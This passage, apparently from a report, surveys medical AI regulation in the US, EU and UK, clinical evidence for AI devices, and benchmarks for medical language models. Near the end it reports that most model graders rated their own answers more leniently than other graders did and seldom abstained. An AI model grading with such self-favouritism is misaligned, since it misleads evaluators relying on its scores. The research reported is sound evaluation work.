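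The European examination is broader in one respect, because a notified body audits the company's quality system before issuing a certificate, while the FDA usually clears a 510(k) device without inspecting the company first. The company must still have a quality system, which must comply with the international standard ISO 13485 as of February 2026, and inspectors may visit later. For premarket approval, the FDA normally inspects the company before making its decision.

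The American system is much more open than the EU's. The FDA publishes a summary for nearly every device it clears, naming the predicate and describing the tests. A European doctor may learn more about how stroke software performed in testing from the FDA's website than from anything published in the EU.

### Generative AI at the FDA

The FDA has no separate route for generative AI. It asks the same questions about intended use and risk as it does for other medical devices. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on what the maker of any AI device should submit, including descriptions of the model, its data and the plan for monitoring it.

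A language model that drafts a radiology report from the scan would have trouble getting clearance through the 510(k) route. Its output is open-ended, so unlike an alert, it can invent a finding or leave one out. That probably raises a different question of safety, so the maker would need a De Novo grant unless someone else had already obtained one for a similar device.

When the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI in November 2024, the agency had authorised nearly a thousand AI devices but none that ran on a large language model. A year later, when the committee considered chatbots for mental health, the FDA had still authorised no generative AI product for that purpose.

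Companies' announcements can blur what the FDA has cleared. In early 2025, the Israeli company Aidoc obtained clearance for software that flags rib fractures and runs on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. The software produces an alert and no text, so the clearance doesn't show whether the FDA would accept a machine-written report. A company can lawfully sell a cleared alert together with a text function that the FDA regards as outside device law or has chosen not to regulate. A buyer who hears that a generative product is "FDA-cleared" should therefore check the FDA's summary to see which function the agency reviewed.

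### The British route and the AI Airlock

The MHRA registers devices when makers notify it, but it does not approve them before sale, and registration is not evidence that anyone has tested them. To sell stroke software in Great Britain, the company can have a British approved body assess it and apply the UK's own mark, UKCA, or it can rely on the software's CE mark. Until 30 June 2030, Britain's transitional rules accept devices that comply with the MDR, and the government announced in 2025 that it would consult on making this permanent. Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules.

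Most companies with an EU certificate have little reason to pay for a British assessment as well, but the British route can be easier for a company without an EU certificate. Britain's risk classes come from a 1993 EU directive, which puts much diagnostic software in class I or IIa. Class I software needs no outside assessor, even if the same product would be in class IIb under the MDR. The MHRA plans to raise these classifications.

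The MHRA uses a regulatory sandbox, the AI Airlock, to find out where these rules don't work for AI. In it, companies, assessors, the health service and the regulator work through the difficulties of real products. The pilot began in 2024. One participant, Philips, brought a language model that drafts the summary of a radiology report, and another brought software that predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are likely to deteriorate.

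The pilot mainly exposed gaps in assessment methods. Makers and assessors had no agreed way to classify what a language model invents or omits, or to decide how many such errors are tolerable. An explanation of the model's output had to suit the clinician who would use it, so a technically correct one could still be useless. The trials also confirmed that products tested before sale still need monitoring in hospitals. These findings come from a handful of products whose makers volunteered. They help the MHRA write better guidance, but completing the Airlock does not give a company a mark or approval for its product.

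### Whether devices should leave the AI Act

The EU rules that combine device law with the AI Act may be removed before they ever apply. Besides changing Rule 11, the European Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, would move the MDR and the IVDR from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, where the Digital Omnibus has since put machinery. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* calls this a disruptive shift.

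According to the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026), most of the AI Act would then no longer apply to medical devices, including the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of deployers. The Commission could instead add AI requirements to device law through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by legislators. It would have to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when doing so.

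The same question arose in negotiations on the Omnibus, a separate law. On 26 March 2026, the European Parliament voted by a large majority to move medical devices to Section B, as Medical Device Network reported. The Council did not accept this. In May, the two institutions agreed to leave devices fully within the AI Act, according to *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, a September statement from TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies. The reform of device law reopens that decision.

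On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the reform. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. TÜV-Verband warned on the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, which suggests that the committee kept the move out of Section A in some form. The vote does not change the law, and devices remain in Section A until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

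### The duplication argument

Industry's case for the move depends on four claims:

1. Device law already puts medical AI through a strict assessment.
2. The AI Act demands much of the same again.
3. Complying with both laws costs time and money without making devices safer.
4. A move to Section B would end the duplication and keep the protection.

Medical software in class IIa and above is largely subject to strict assessment. According to the German manufacturers' association BVMed, the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) provides for conformity assessment (often with a notified body), harmonised standards, market surveillance, and duties to monitor devices and report incidents. BVMed also argues in E-HEALTH-COM (2026) that nearly all of the 51 notified bodies are already designated for medical software, some of which is AI. That experience is valuable, because an assessor who knows stroke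 care can probably judge stroke software better than an AI specialist who doesn't. But a designation for software doesn't show that a body can judge training data, and the Medical Device Coordination Group states that the device regulations don't explicitly address risks specific to AI.

Whether the AI Act demands the same again depends on the requirement. The group's guidance and the doctors' paper allow a rough comparison.

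| Subject | Device law | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Throughout the device's life, for health and safety | Risks to fundamental rights |
| Quality system | Required | AI elements, which can go into the same system |
| Data | Clinical data must represent the intended patients | Rules for training, validation and testing data, and a search for bias |
| Records | Tracing of each device through the supply chain | Automatic logs of what the system did |
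| Human oversight | Safe design and reduction of user errors | Means to supervise the system, disregard it and stop it |
| Hospitals | No concept of a deployer | Duties to arrange oversight, check input data, monitor the system and report incidents |
| Monitoring after sale | Required | Interaction with other AI systems, where relevant |

The overlap is large for risk management, quality systems and monitoring, but small for logs and the hospital's duties. A requirement to log alerts may burden the stroke company, but it is not a duplicate, because the MDR doesn't require the same log. To justify removing the requirement, industry would have to argue that the log is not worth the burden.

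The disagreement over cost is partly about how well the two laws can work together. The German chambers of commerce, DIHK (2026), complain that the AI Act adds overlapping rules to already demanding device laws. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, replies that the Act already lets manufacturers combine their procedures and documents, and that stable legislation with more guidance would help industry more than another change. Using one file and one assessor should remove most of the plain repetition, but a company will still have to pay for the additional work, and its assessor may charge more for a longer examination.

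Industry had a stronger argument about readiness. The industry association BVMed pointed out in *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (March 2026) that member states had not finished appointing authorities, that no notified bodies authorised under the AI Act were available and that harmonised standards were missing. Manufacturers can't obtain certificates without authorised assessors. But this is an argument for more time, and the Omnibus has since given manufacturers another year. It also lets certain device assessors examine AI for an interim period. If standards and assessors are still missing in 2028, industry will have a stronger case for more time.

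The claim that a move to Section B would keep the protection is the weakest of the four. The Bundesärztekammer objects that the Commission could take a requirement "into account" and still lower it. It also sees no replacement for the deployer's duties. Suppose a hospital leaves the stroke software running after replacing its scanner, and the alerts become unreliable. Under the AI Act, the hospital must itself monitor the system and inform the provider. The MDR puts most duties on the manufacturer, which may not know about the new scanner. Patients would still have some protection because hospitals also have professional and national duties, but those duties differ between countries.

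The doctors want the move to take effect only once the new rules for devices apply, because otherwise neither set of rules would protect patients in the meantime. The articles that the Bundesärztekammer reproduces let the Commission write AI requirements for devices but set no deadline. For machinery, by contrast, the Omnibus requires matching rules by August 2028. If the reform became law before then without a similar deadline, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would never start to apply to stroke software as a regulated product, and nothing would have to replace them.

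The move may not simplify assessment as promised. Bitkom's *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), a paper from the German digital industry association, supports the move but warns that Annex III could still make some medical devices high-risk. Software that sorts emergency patients is the most likely case. At present, the device procedure takes precedence for such a product, so one notified body checks everything. After the move, its maker might need both a notified body's assessment under device law and a separate self-assessment under the AI Act. That would be closer to duplication than the present arrangement, and legislators would need to resolve it in the text of the law.

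### The testing association's objections

TÜV-Verband accuses the reform's supporters of using cuts to bureaucracy as a pretext for removing the AI rules. In July, it warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the Commission's proposal would largely abolish unannounced audits, which EU legislators had introduced after the PIP breast implant scandal. The proposal would also end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing device certificates, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*.

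Moving medical devices out of the AI Act and reducing checks under the MDR are separate changes, though the debate often treats them as one. If devices were moved out of the AI Act, a notified body would still examine class IIb stroke software under the MDR but would no longer have to check the AI Act's requirements. Fewer unannounced visits and the lower risk classes proposed for some software would reduce independent assessment whatever happens to the AI Act.

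TÜV-Verband has an obvious interest in the outcome, because its members include notified bodies, which get more business when more checks are required. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, certified PIP. The association's entry in the German lobbying register, *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (2024), lists the system of independent third-party testing among the things it wants the law to serve. BVMed also has an interest, since fewer checks mean lower costs for its members. Doctors' associations reach a conclusion similar to TÜV-Verband's about the AI Act, which carries some weight because doctors do not sell certificates, although they have their own interest in keeping control of decisions about patients.

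The positions of BVMed and the Bundesärztekammer are closer than their statements make them appear. BVMed wants any additional duties built into the MDR. The Bundesärztekammer would prefer to drop the move, but would accept it if legislators copied the high-risk requirements and the deployer's duties into the MDR in full. Manufacturers would then have a single law to follow, and patients would keep the same protection. This would also test the industry's argument, because a manufacturer that objects only to duplication would have no reason to oppose it.

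## Clinical evidence for medical AI

Assessors of stroke software will have to decide what the company's studies prove, whichever EU law ends up covering medical AI. A company can make three claims, each of which needs a different kind of study: that its software computes correctly, that the output matches the patient's true condition, and that using it improves care.

| Claim | For stroke software | Study that can support it | What the study leaves open |
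|---|---|---|---|
| It computes correctly | It processes every scan it should and gives the same answer each time | Technical tests on stored scans or test objects | Whether the answer is true |
| Its output matches the patient's condition | It flags scans that show a blocked artery and leaves the others alone | Comparison with a reliable diagnosis, on stored scans and then on new patients | Whether patients do better |
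| Its use improves care | Patients get treatment sooner and recover better | A trial of care with and without the software, ideally randomised | Whether the benefit holds in other hospitals |

In *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, Qin, Moghadasi and colleagues (2026) found good evidence for some claims about AI that measures fatty deposits in the heart's arteries, and none for others. In one study, software took 5.7 seconds to make a measurement that took experts about 26 minutes, and the results agreed closely. But when researchers ran the same patients' scans through different companies' products, the results differed systematically, so they can't all have been right.

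The measurements help predict heart attacks. In a study of 23,314 adults, researchers checked how often a prediction method ranked someone who later had a heart attack or died of heart disease as higher risk than someone who did not. Adding the AI measurement raised the rate from 78.3 to 79.8 per cent. Qin and colleagues found no randomised trial with results on whether treatment guided by the measurement prevents heart attacks.

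Companies often start with a retrospective study, in which they run the software on stored scans. This is quick and puts no patient at risk, but the software will look better than it is if the researchers choose only clear images and obvious blockages. In a prospective study, researchers set the rules first and then include patients as they arrive, even if their scans are blurred. This measures accuracy more fairly, but it doesn't show what doctors do with the output.

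Doctors may follow incorrect advice from AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts but not how often they do. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* therefore recommends comparing the software alone, doctors alone, and doctors with the software. It cites a review of 106 experiments, not all medical, in which people working with AI did slightly worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

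### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have it.

Suppose the stroke software flags 57 of 60 scans that show a blockage. Its sensitivity in this study is 95 per cent, but another 60 patients might give a different figure. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range for the true sensitivity, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 studies. One common version, the Wilson interval, contains every value *p* for which

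|observed share − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *n* is the number of patients with the disease. For 57 of 60, the interval runs from about 86 to 98 per cent. For 190 of 200, which is also 95 per cent, it runs from about 91 to 97 per cent. If the company claims a sensitivity of at least 90 per cent, only the larger study supports the claim.

Many studies of authorised devices may be closer in size to the smaller example. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Fewer than half of the summaries gave a sample size, and the median among those was 300. If a fifth of 300 patients have the disease, the study has 60 cases. The confidence interval also accounts only for chance. If the company left out the blurred scans, a larger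 study will narrow the interval but won't correct the resulting error.

The predictive values depend on how common the disease is. The table shows what happens if software with 95 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity examines 10,000 people.

| | 1% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct alarms | 95 | 1,900 |
| False alarms | 990 | 800 |
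| Share of alarms that are right | about 9% | about 70% |

The software is equally accurate in both columns, but the first has far more healthy people who can set off a false alarm. In breast screening, where few women have cancer, false alarms cause anxiety and unnecessary invasive procedures (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

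A company can make the predictive value look high by testing equal numbers of sick and healthy people. With 100 of each, the same software would raise 95 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so about 90 per cent of its alarms would be right. A hospital can work out a more realistic figure from the sensitivity, the specificity and the share of its own patients who have the disease. But Lin and colleagues found that only 24 per cent of the summaries gave the sensitivity and 22 per cent gave the specificity.

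### Data from new hospitals

Sensitivity and specificity can also change from one hospital to another. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, describe a problem that could make the X-ray software unreliable. In one widely used public collection of images, 80 per cent of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A model trained on these images can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It will still do well on other images from the same collection, because most of the patients with a collapsed lung have tubes there too. In a hospital, it may miss the undiagnosed patients the alert is meant to find.

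External validation, which means testing on data from hospitals that played no part in developing the software, can expose such faults. A study at several hospitals isn't necessarily external, because those hospitals may have supplied the training data.

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it caught only 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and 12 per cent of its alerts were right. These figures come from one hospital network and may differ elsewhere. Sánchez explains that doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how the model performs across thousands of patients.

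A hospital can protect itself with a silent test, in which it runs the software on current patients, hides the output from doctors, and later compares it with the diagnoses. The test doesn't affect anyone's treatment, but it can't show how doctors would respond to the software's alerts. According to Hussein and colleagues, most American hospitals use predictive models, but only two-thirds check them for accuracy and half for bias.

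### What randomised trials have measured

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without the software, so any large difference between the groups probably comes from the software. Breast screening has some of the best evidence of this kind. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other, AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read the image.

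The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial's aim was to show that AI was not more than 20 per cent worse. The confidence interval ran from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more, so the result narrowly met that standard. In earlier results, which Sánchez summarises, AI raised cancers found at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

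Counting both kinds of cancer, doctors diagnosed about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the other. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Apart from any difference due to chance, the extra cancers in the AI group are either ones that AI helped to find early or ones that would never have caused harm. Finding the harmless ones, known as overdiagnosis, leads to needless treatment.

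In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel takes the more hopeful view because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since harmless cancers also tend to be small and not to spread. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Sensitivity in the trial was higher with AI, at 80.5 per cent compared with 73.8 per cent, but overdiagnosed cancers count as correct detections and so raise sensitivity too.

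Other trials have also measured steps towards better health. In a trial with 685 patients, software that points out growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Most of the gain was in small adenomas, and the trial did not measure bowel cancer. In another trial, four hospitals introduced stroke-alert software one after another in random order. Among 243 treated patients, the procedure to remove the clot began about 11 minutes sooner with the software. The researchers designed the trial to detect a change in speed, and it was too small to show whether patients recovered better.

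### The record of authorised devices

Few authorised devices have public evidence as strong as this. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024.

| Public information at authorisation | Devices | Share of all 903 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study, retrospective | 193 | 21.4% |
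| Clinical performance study, prospective but not randomised | 41 | 4.5% |
| Clinical performance study, randomised | 12 | 1.3% |
| Clinical performance study, design not stated | 259 | 28.7% |
| Statement that there was no such study | 218 | 24.1% |
| No information either way | 180 | 19.9% |

Altogether, 505 devices (55.9 per cent) had a reported study. Of those 505, Windecker and colleagues report that 2.4 per cent had randomised trials and 8.1 per cent had other prospective studies. Fewer than a third had separate information for men and women, and fewer than a quarter had it for different age groups.

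These figures cover only publicly available information. A company's full submission can run to hundreds of pages, so the FDA may have seen studies that the short public summary omits. Europe has no comparable public list of AI devices, so the same count is harder to make there.

Newer counts are similar. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review 1,227 summaries of devices authorised up to July 2025. The share with prospective testing stayed at about 10 per cent over the years, while the share with testing at several sites rose from 20 to over 50 per cent. The model's answers on these points matched those of human readers in more than four-fifths of the summaries the readers checked, which is enough to show a broad trend.

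*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent count. It covered devices authorised up to December 2025 and linked only 34 of them to registered trials, four of which the paper's table classes as retrospective. For three of the 34 devices, the trial's main outcome was something patients would feel, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

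The title overstates the finding, because the researchers found trials mainly through links on the FDA's summary pages and did not search for unregistered studies. They list no trial conducted in a single country outside the United States, so they appear to have missed MASAI, although the FDA had cleared the software it tested. Three is therefore a minimum, but even several times that number would be a tiny share of 1,357.

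### Missing evidence and recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether devices without clinical evidence fail more often. The study matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices. About 43 per cent of these events happened within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjustment for type of manufacturer, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

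The missing validation did not necessarily cause the recalls. Many devices on the FDA's list are machines with an AI component, and their other parts can also fail. The recalls that Lin and colleagues list include a probe whose handle could crack and scanners in which grease could leave marks on images of the head. A clinical study of the AI would probably not have prevented either recall.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Companies had recalled 7.8 per cent of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. After adjustment for hardware and many other factors, devices with no information about a study had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with one, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.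 Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate about 4.5 times that of software alone.

Ren and colleagues adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers had already reported. Poor testing could have caused some of those problems, so the adjustment may also have hidden part of a real effect. Only 43 devices were recalled, too few for any model to separate these influences well. In an exploratory analysis, Li and colleagues found that devices with clinical testing had less than half the rate of first reports of malfunction or harm of devices without it, but the two groups may also differ in other ways.

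The link between missing evidence and recalls is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Recalls are also a poor measure of diagnostic accuracy, because a company recalls a product only after somebody notices a fault. Software that misses patients without an obvious malfunction, as the sepsis model did, could stay in use for years.

### Should regulators demand trials?

The case for compulsory trials is partly about incentives. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors reward a company for getting clearance and that insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not patients do better. A company that spends years on a trial therefore risks losing the market to a competitor that doesn't. If the law required both companies to run trials, the careful one would no longer be at a disadvantage. A wrong diagnosis can do as much harm as a bad drug, and new drugs already have to pass clinical trials.

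The case against requiring trials is that they cost money and delay products that could help patients. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the recall study's numbers, and stressed its commitment to patients' access to safe and effective devices. The delay can last years. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. Small companies may not survive such a wait, which would leave hospitals with fewer products.

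Delaying a product harms patients only if the product works, and nobody knows whether it does until a good study tests it. As a compromise, Lee and colleagues suggest that regulators could issue clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirmatory data. Patients would get early access, and the company would have a strong reason to finish its study. But at the deadline, a regulator might have to withdraw a product that hospitals had come to rely on.

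Software also changes faster than trials can finish. MASAI tested version 1.7 of its software, and the maker has since released version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the two on stored mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, the two were nearly equal, at 44.5 and 45.0 per cent. A comparison like this can justify applying a trial's results to a later version without repeating the trial, as long as doctors use the software in the same way. This one also suggests that the update would do little to reduce interval cancers, even though it improved the overall score.

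The objection about size is harder to answer. Qin and colleagues calculate that a trial of AI-guided heart treatment in the people with the fewest deposits would have to be impractically large. The rarer heart attacks are, the more participants a trial needs. For example, if better treatment cut heart attacks from 10 to 9 per 1,000 people, a trial would need almost 300,000 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If it cut them from 100 to 90 per 1,000, about 27,000 would be enough.

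Abulibdeh and colleagues propose gathering evidence in three stages. A company would test its software on varied stored data before clearance, run a prospective study with at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and then complete a trial of patient outcomes with at least 2,000 patients. The first two stages are reasonable and would provide better evidence than much of what is now public. But 2,000 patients are too few for many outcomes. If the software reduced deaths from 10 to 9 per cent, a trial of that size would have only about a 12 per cent chance of detecting the reduction, so a company could get an inconclusive result after years of work.

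It would be better to match the required study to the claim. If a company says only that its software measures deposits in the heart's arteries as well as an expert and much faster, it needs to prove this on patients from hospitals that were not used to develop the software. If it says that doctors should use the measurement to decide who gets medication, it needs a trial of what happens to those patients. A trial should also be required when software replaces a human reader, as it did for many of the women in MASAI. Such trials should also report what the software got wrong. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that only 7 per cent of 41 randomised trials of machine learning did this in detail.

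## Testing language models for medical use

Sensitivity and specificity work for stroke software because each alert is either right or wrong, but a language model's answer can be partly right. For example, a model asked about a patient with gout and failing kidneys may write six paragraphs and get one wrong. Even a good answer doesn't help if the reader misunderstands it.

The table lists the main kinds of test, from the weakest evidence about patient care to the strongest.

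| Test | How testers score it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Share of answers that match the key | Conversation, missing information, the reader |
| Conversations marked against rubrics | Points for each criterion that a reply meets | Errors that no criterion covers |
| Task suites | A separate measure for each task, often averaged | How the tasks fit together in daily work |
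| Expert review of real queries | Doctors judge or rank the replies | What the person who asked does next |
| Trials with patients or clinicians | Decisions or outcomes with and without the model | Other models and other settings |

Most research uses weaker kinds of study. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 2.5 per cent had a randomised, controlled or prospective design, and 84 were randomised trials. The total includes reviews and commentaries, so the share among experiments is somewhat higher.

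### Exam questions

The best-known medical benchmark, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical board exams, including the American licensing exam. A program marks the answers against a key, so the test is cheap to run and the marking is not open to dispute. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025) report in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* that OpenAI's models score above 95 per cent. A human candidate needs about 60 per cent to pass. The three were FDA scientists when they wrote the paper, which gives their own views rather than the agency's policy.

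Scores this high no longer distinguish good models from better ones. The multiple-choice format also helps the model, because one of the options is always right. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which medical models' performance fell by 39 per cent when they had to answer without options. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes another study, in which a leading model's success on exam questions only weakly predicted its success on real cases. Model rankings could even reverse when the researchers switched to cases from health records.

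A medical exam question contains every fact needed to answer it, but a patient may not mention a crucial symptom. Published exam questions may also be in a model's training data. Passing an exam is no longer much of a reason for a hospital to buy a model, although a hospital can reasonably reject one that fails.

### Conversations marked against doctors' rubrics

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, which tests free-form replies. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 marking criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 doctors who have practised in 60 countries. The conversations are realistic, but some are synthetic and others come from people who were trying to make models fail.

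The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation. Doctors have written a rubric for each conversation that lists what the reply should or should not contain. Each criterion is worth a number of points, which is negative for harmful content. A second language model checks which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the total points for those criteria divided by the maximum possible.

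Suppose a user reports chest pain. A rubric might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about breathlessness, and 5 for using plain language, and subtract 10 for advising the user to wait until morning. A reply that recommends an ambulance in plain language but asks no questions would get 15 of 20 possible points, or 0.75.

OpenAI's o3 had the highest average in the company's 2025 tests, at 0.60. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that o3 and GPT-4.1 also outscored replies written by doctors. A harder version, HealthBench Professional, followed in 2026 and covers consultations, documentation and medical research. OpenAI reports that on this test GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and internet access (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*).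 LLM Stats, a website that tracks scores, lists four results in *HealthBench Professional*, all from the models' makers. The highest is 0.660, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

In these results, models meet more of the criteria than doctors do, perhaps partly because their replies are longer. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models for short, normal and detailed replies on another rubric-based test. One model's typical reply grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and both models' scores rose with length. A doctor's brief, correct answer to a colleague may therefore score lower than a model's longer answer that mentions more.

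### Errors that rubrics miss

A more serious problem is that a dangerous error may not lower the score at all. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had o3 answer questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. Another model then inserted a single error into each answer and changed nothing else. There were 13 kinds of error, including wrong doses, missed emergencies and treatments unsafe for the particular patient. Twelve reviewers, five of them doctors, examined 117 of the altered HealthBench answers. In 80 per cent of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

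On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie between the original answer and the damaged one. In one example, an answer recommending a hundred times the safe dose scored the same as the safe answer. The summary figure for each benchmark was the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, plus half the share of ties. A perfect rubric would get 1, and random scoring would get about 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599, which is about what a benchmark would get if the original scored higher in 25% of pairs, the damaged answer scored higher in 5%, and the rest tied.

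Rubrics can penalise only the errors their writers anticipated. Doctors writing criteria for a question about chest pain will expect some replies to play down the danger and include a criterion for that, but they can't list every wrong dose of every drug a reply might mention. The reviewers strongly agreed that wrong doses and wrong treatment thresholds could change a patient's care, yet these errors were among those that affected scores least. HealthBench Professional did little better than chance, probably in part because it has about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench.

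Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. When they added a criterion for each known type of error, the grader caught 91 per cent of the invented evidence, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones that were not in its training data. They then had a program check each claim in 380 tied pairs against web searches. It flagged the planted error in about 78 per cent of the pairs, but it also flagged claims in 55 per cent of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, because nobody had verified the original answers.

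The experiment shows that a dangerous answer can get a high HealthBench score. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens in practice, because the planted errors may differ from those that models make on their own.

Even when a rubric contains the right safety criterion, a model can make up for failing it by meeting other criteria. Jiang and colleagues describe a small study with five deliberately difficult scenarios and 184 criteria. The models met 80 to 90 per cent of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32 to 42 per cent of those that doctors considered essential for safety. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend capping the score of any answer that fails an essential criterion. The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues gives no points for an answer with a safety-critical error.

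### Doctors and models as graders

OpenAI found that GPT-4.1, the model that grades HealthBench replies, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. This result is encouraging, although agreement among doctors was itself not very high.

Philipp and colleagues compared nine model graders with ten doctors on 3,800 German questions from medical students' flashcards. Five models had answered each question, and the graders marked every answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

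κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two graders agree on 84 per cent of answers and would agree on 60 per cent by chance, κ is 0.24/0.40, or 0.6. Pairs of doctors averaged 0.61. The best model grader, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.69 against the doctors' majority verdict. Individual doctors averaged 0.71 against the majority of the other nine, so the model was nearly as good a grader as the average doctor. The weakest model scored 0.33.

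Five of the models graded their own answers and other models' answers. Four rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points higher than graders from other model families did, while the fifth rated its own 4 points lower. In five of six comparisons, graders were also more lenient towards a closely related model from the same family. The measure doesn't fully separate favouritism from general leniency, because a grader that is lenient towards every model would also be lenient towards itself. But either fault could change which of two products scores higher, so an evaluator should at least choose a grader unrelated to both.

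Model graders also rarely abstained when they couldn't judge an answer. The typical doctor abstained on about 3 per cent of the answers to the easiest questions and 14 per cent of those to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on no more than about half a per cent of answers overall, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. These were short flashcard answers, and the doctors had a reference answer to consult. Long advice about a complicated patient is harder to grade, so marking it confidently is riskier.

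Garcia and colleagues compare fixed benchmarks, doctors and model graders as ways to test language models. Benchmarks cover few clinical tasks, and developers may tune a model to them. Doctors can judge whether an error would alter a patient's treatment, but they have biases, which testers can reduce by hiding who wrote each answer, randomising the order and using structured forms. Model graders are cheap enough for testers to keep checking a product after a hospital has installed it, but the graders' mistakes carry over into the product's score.

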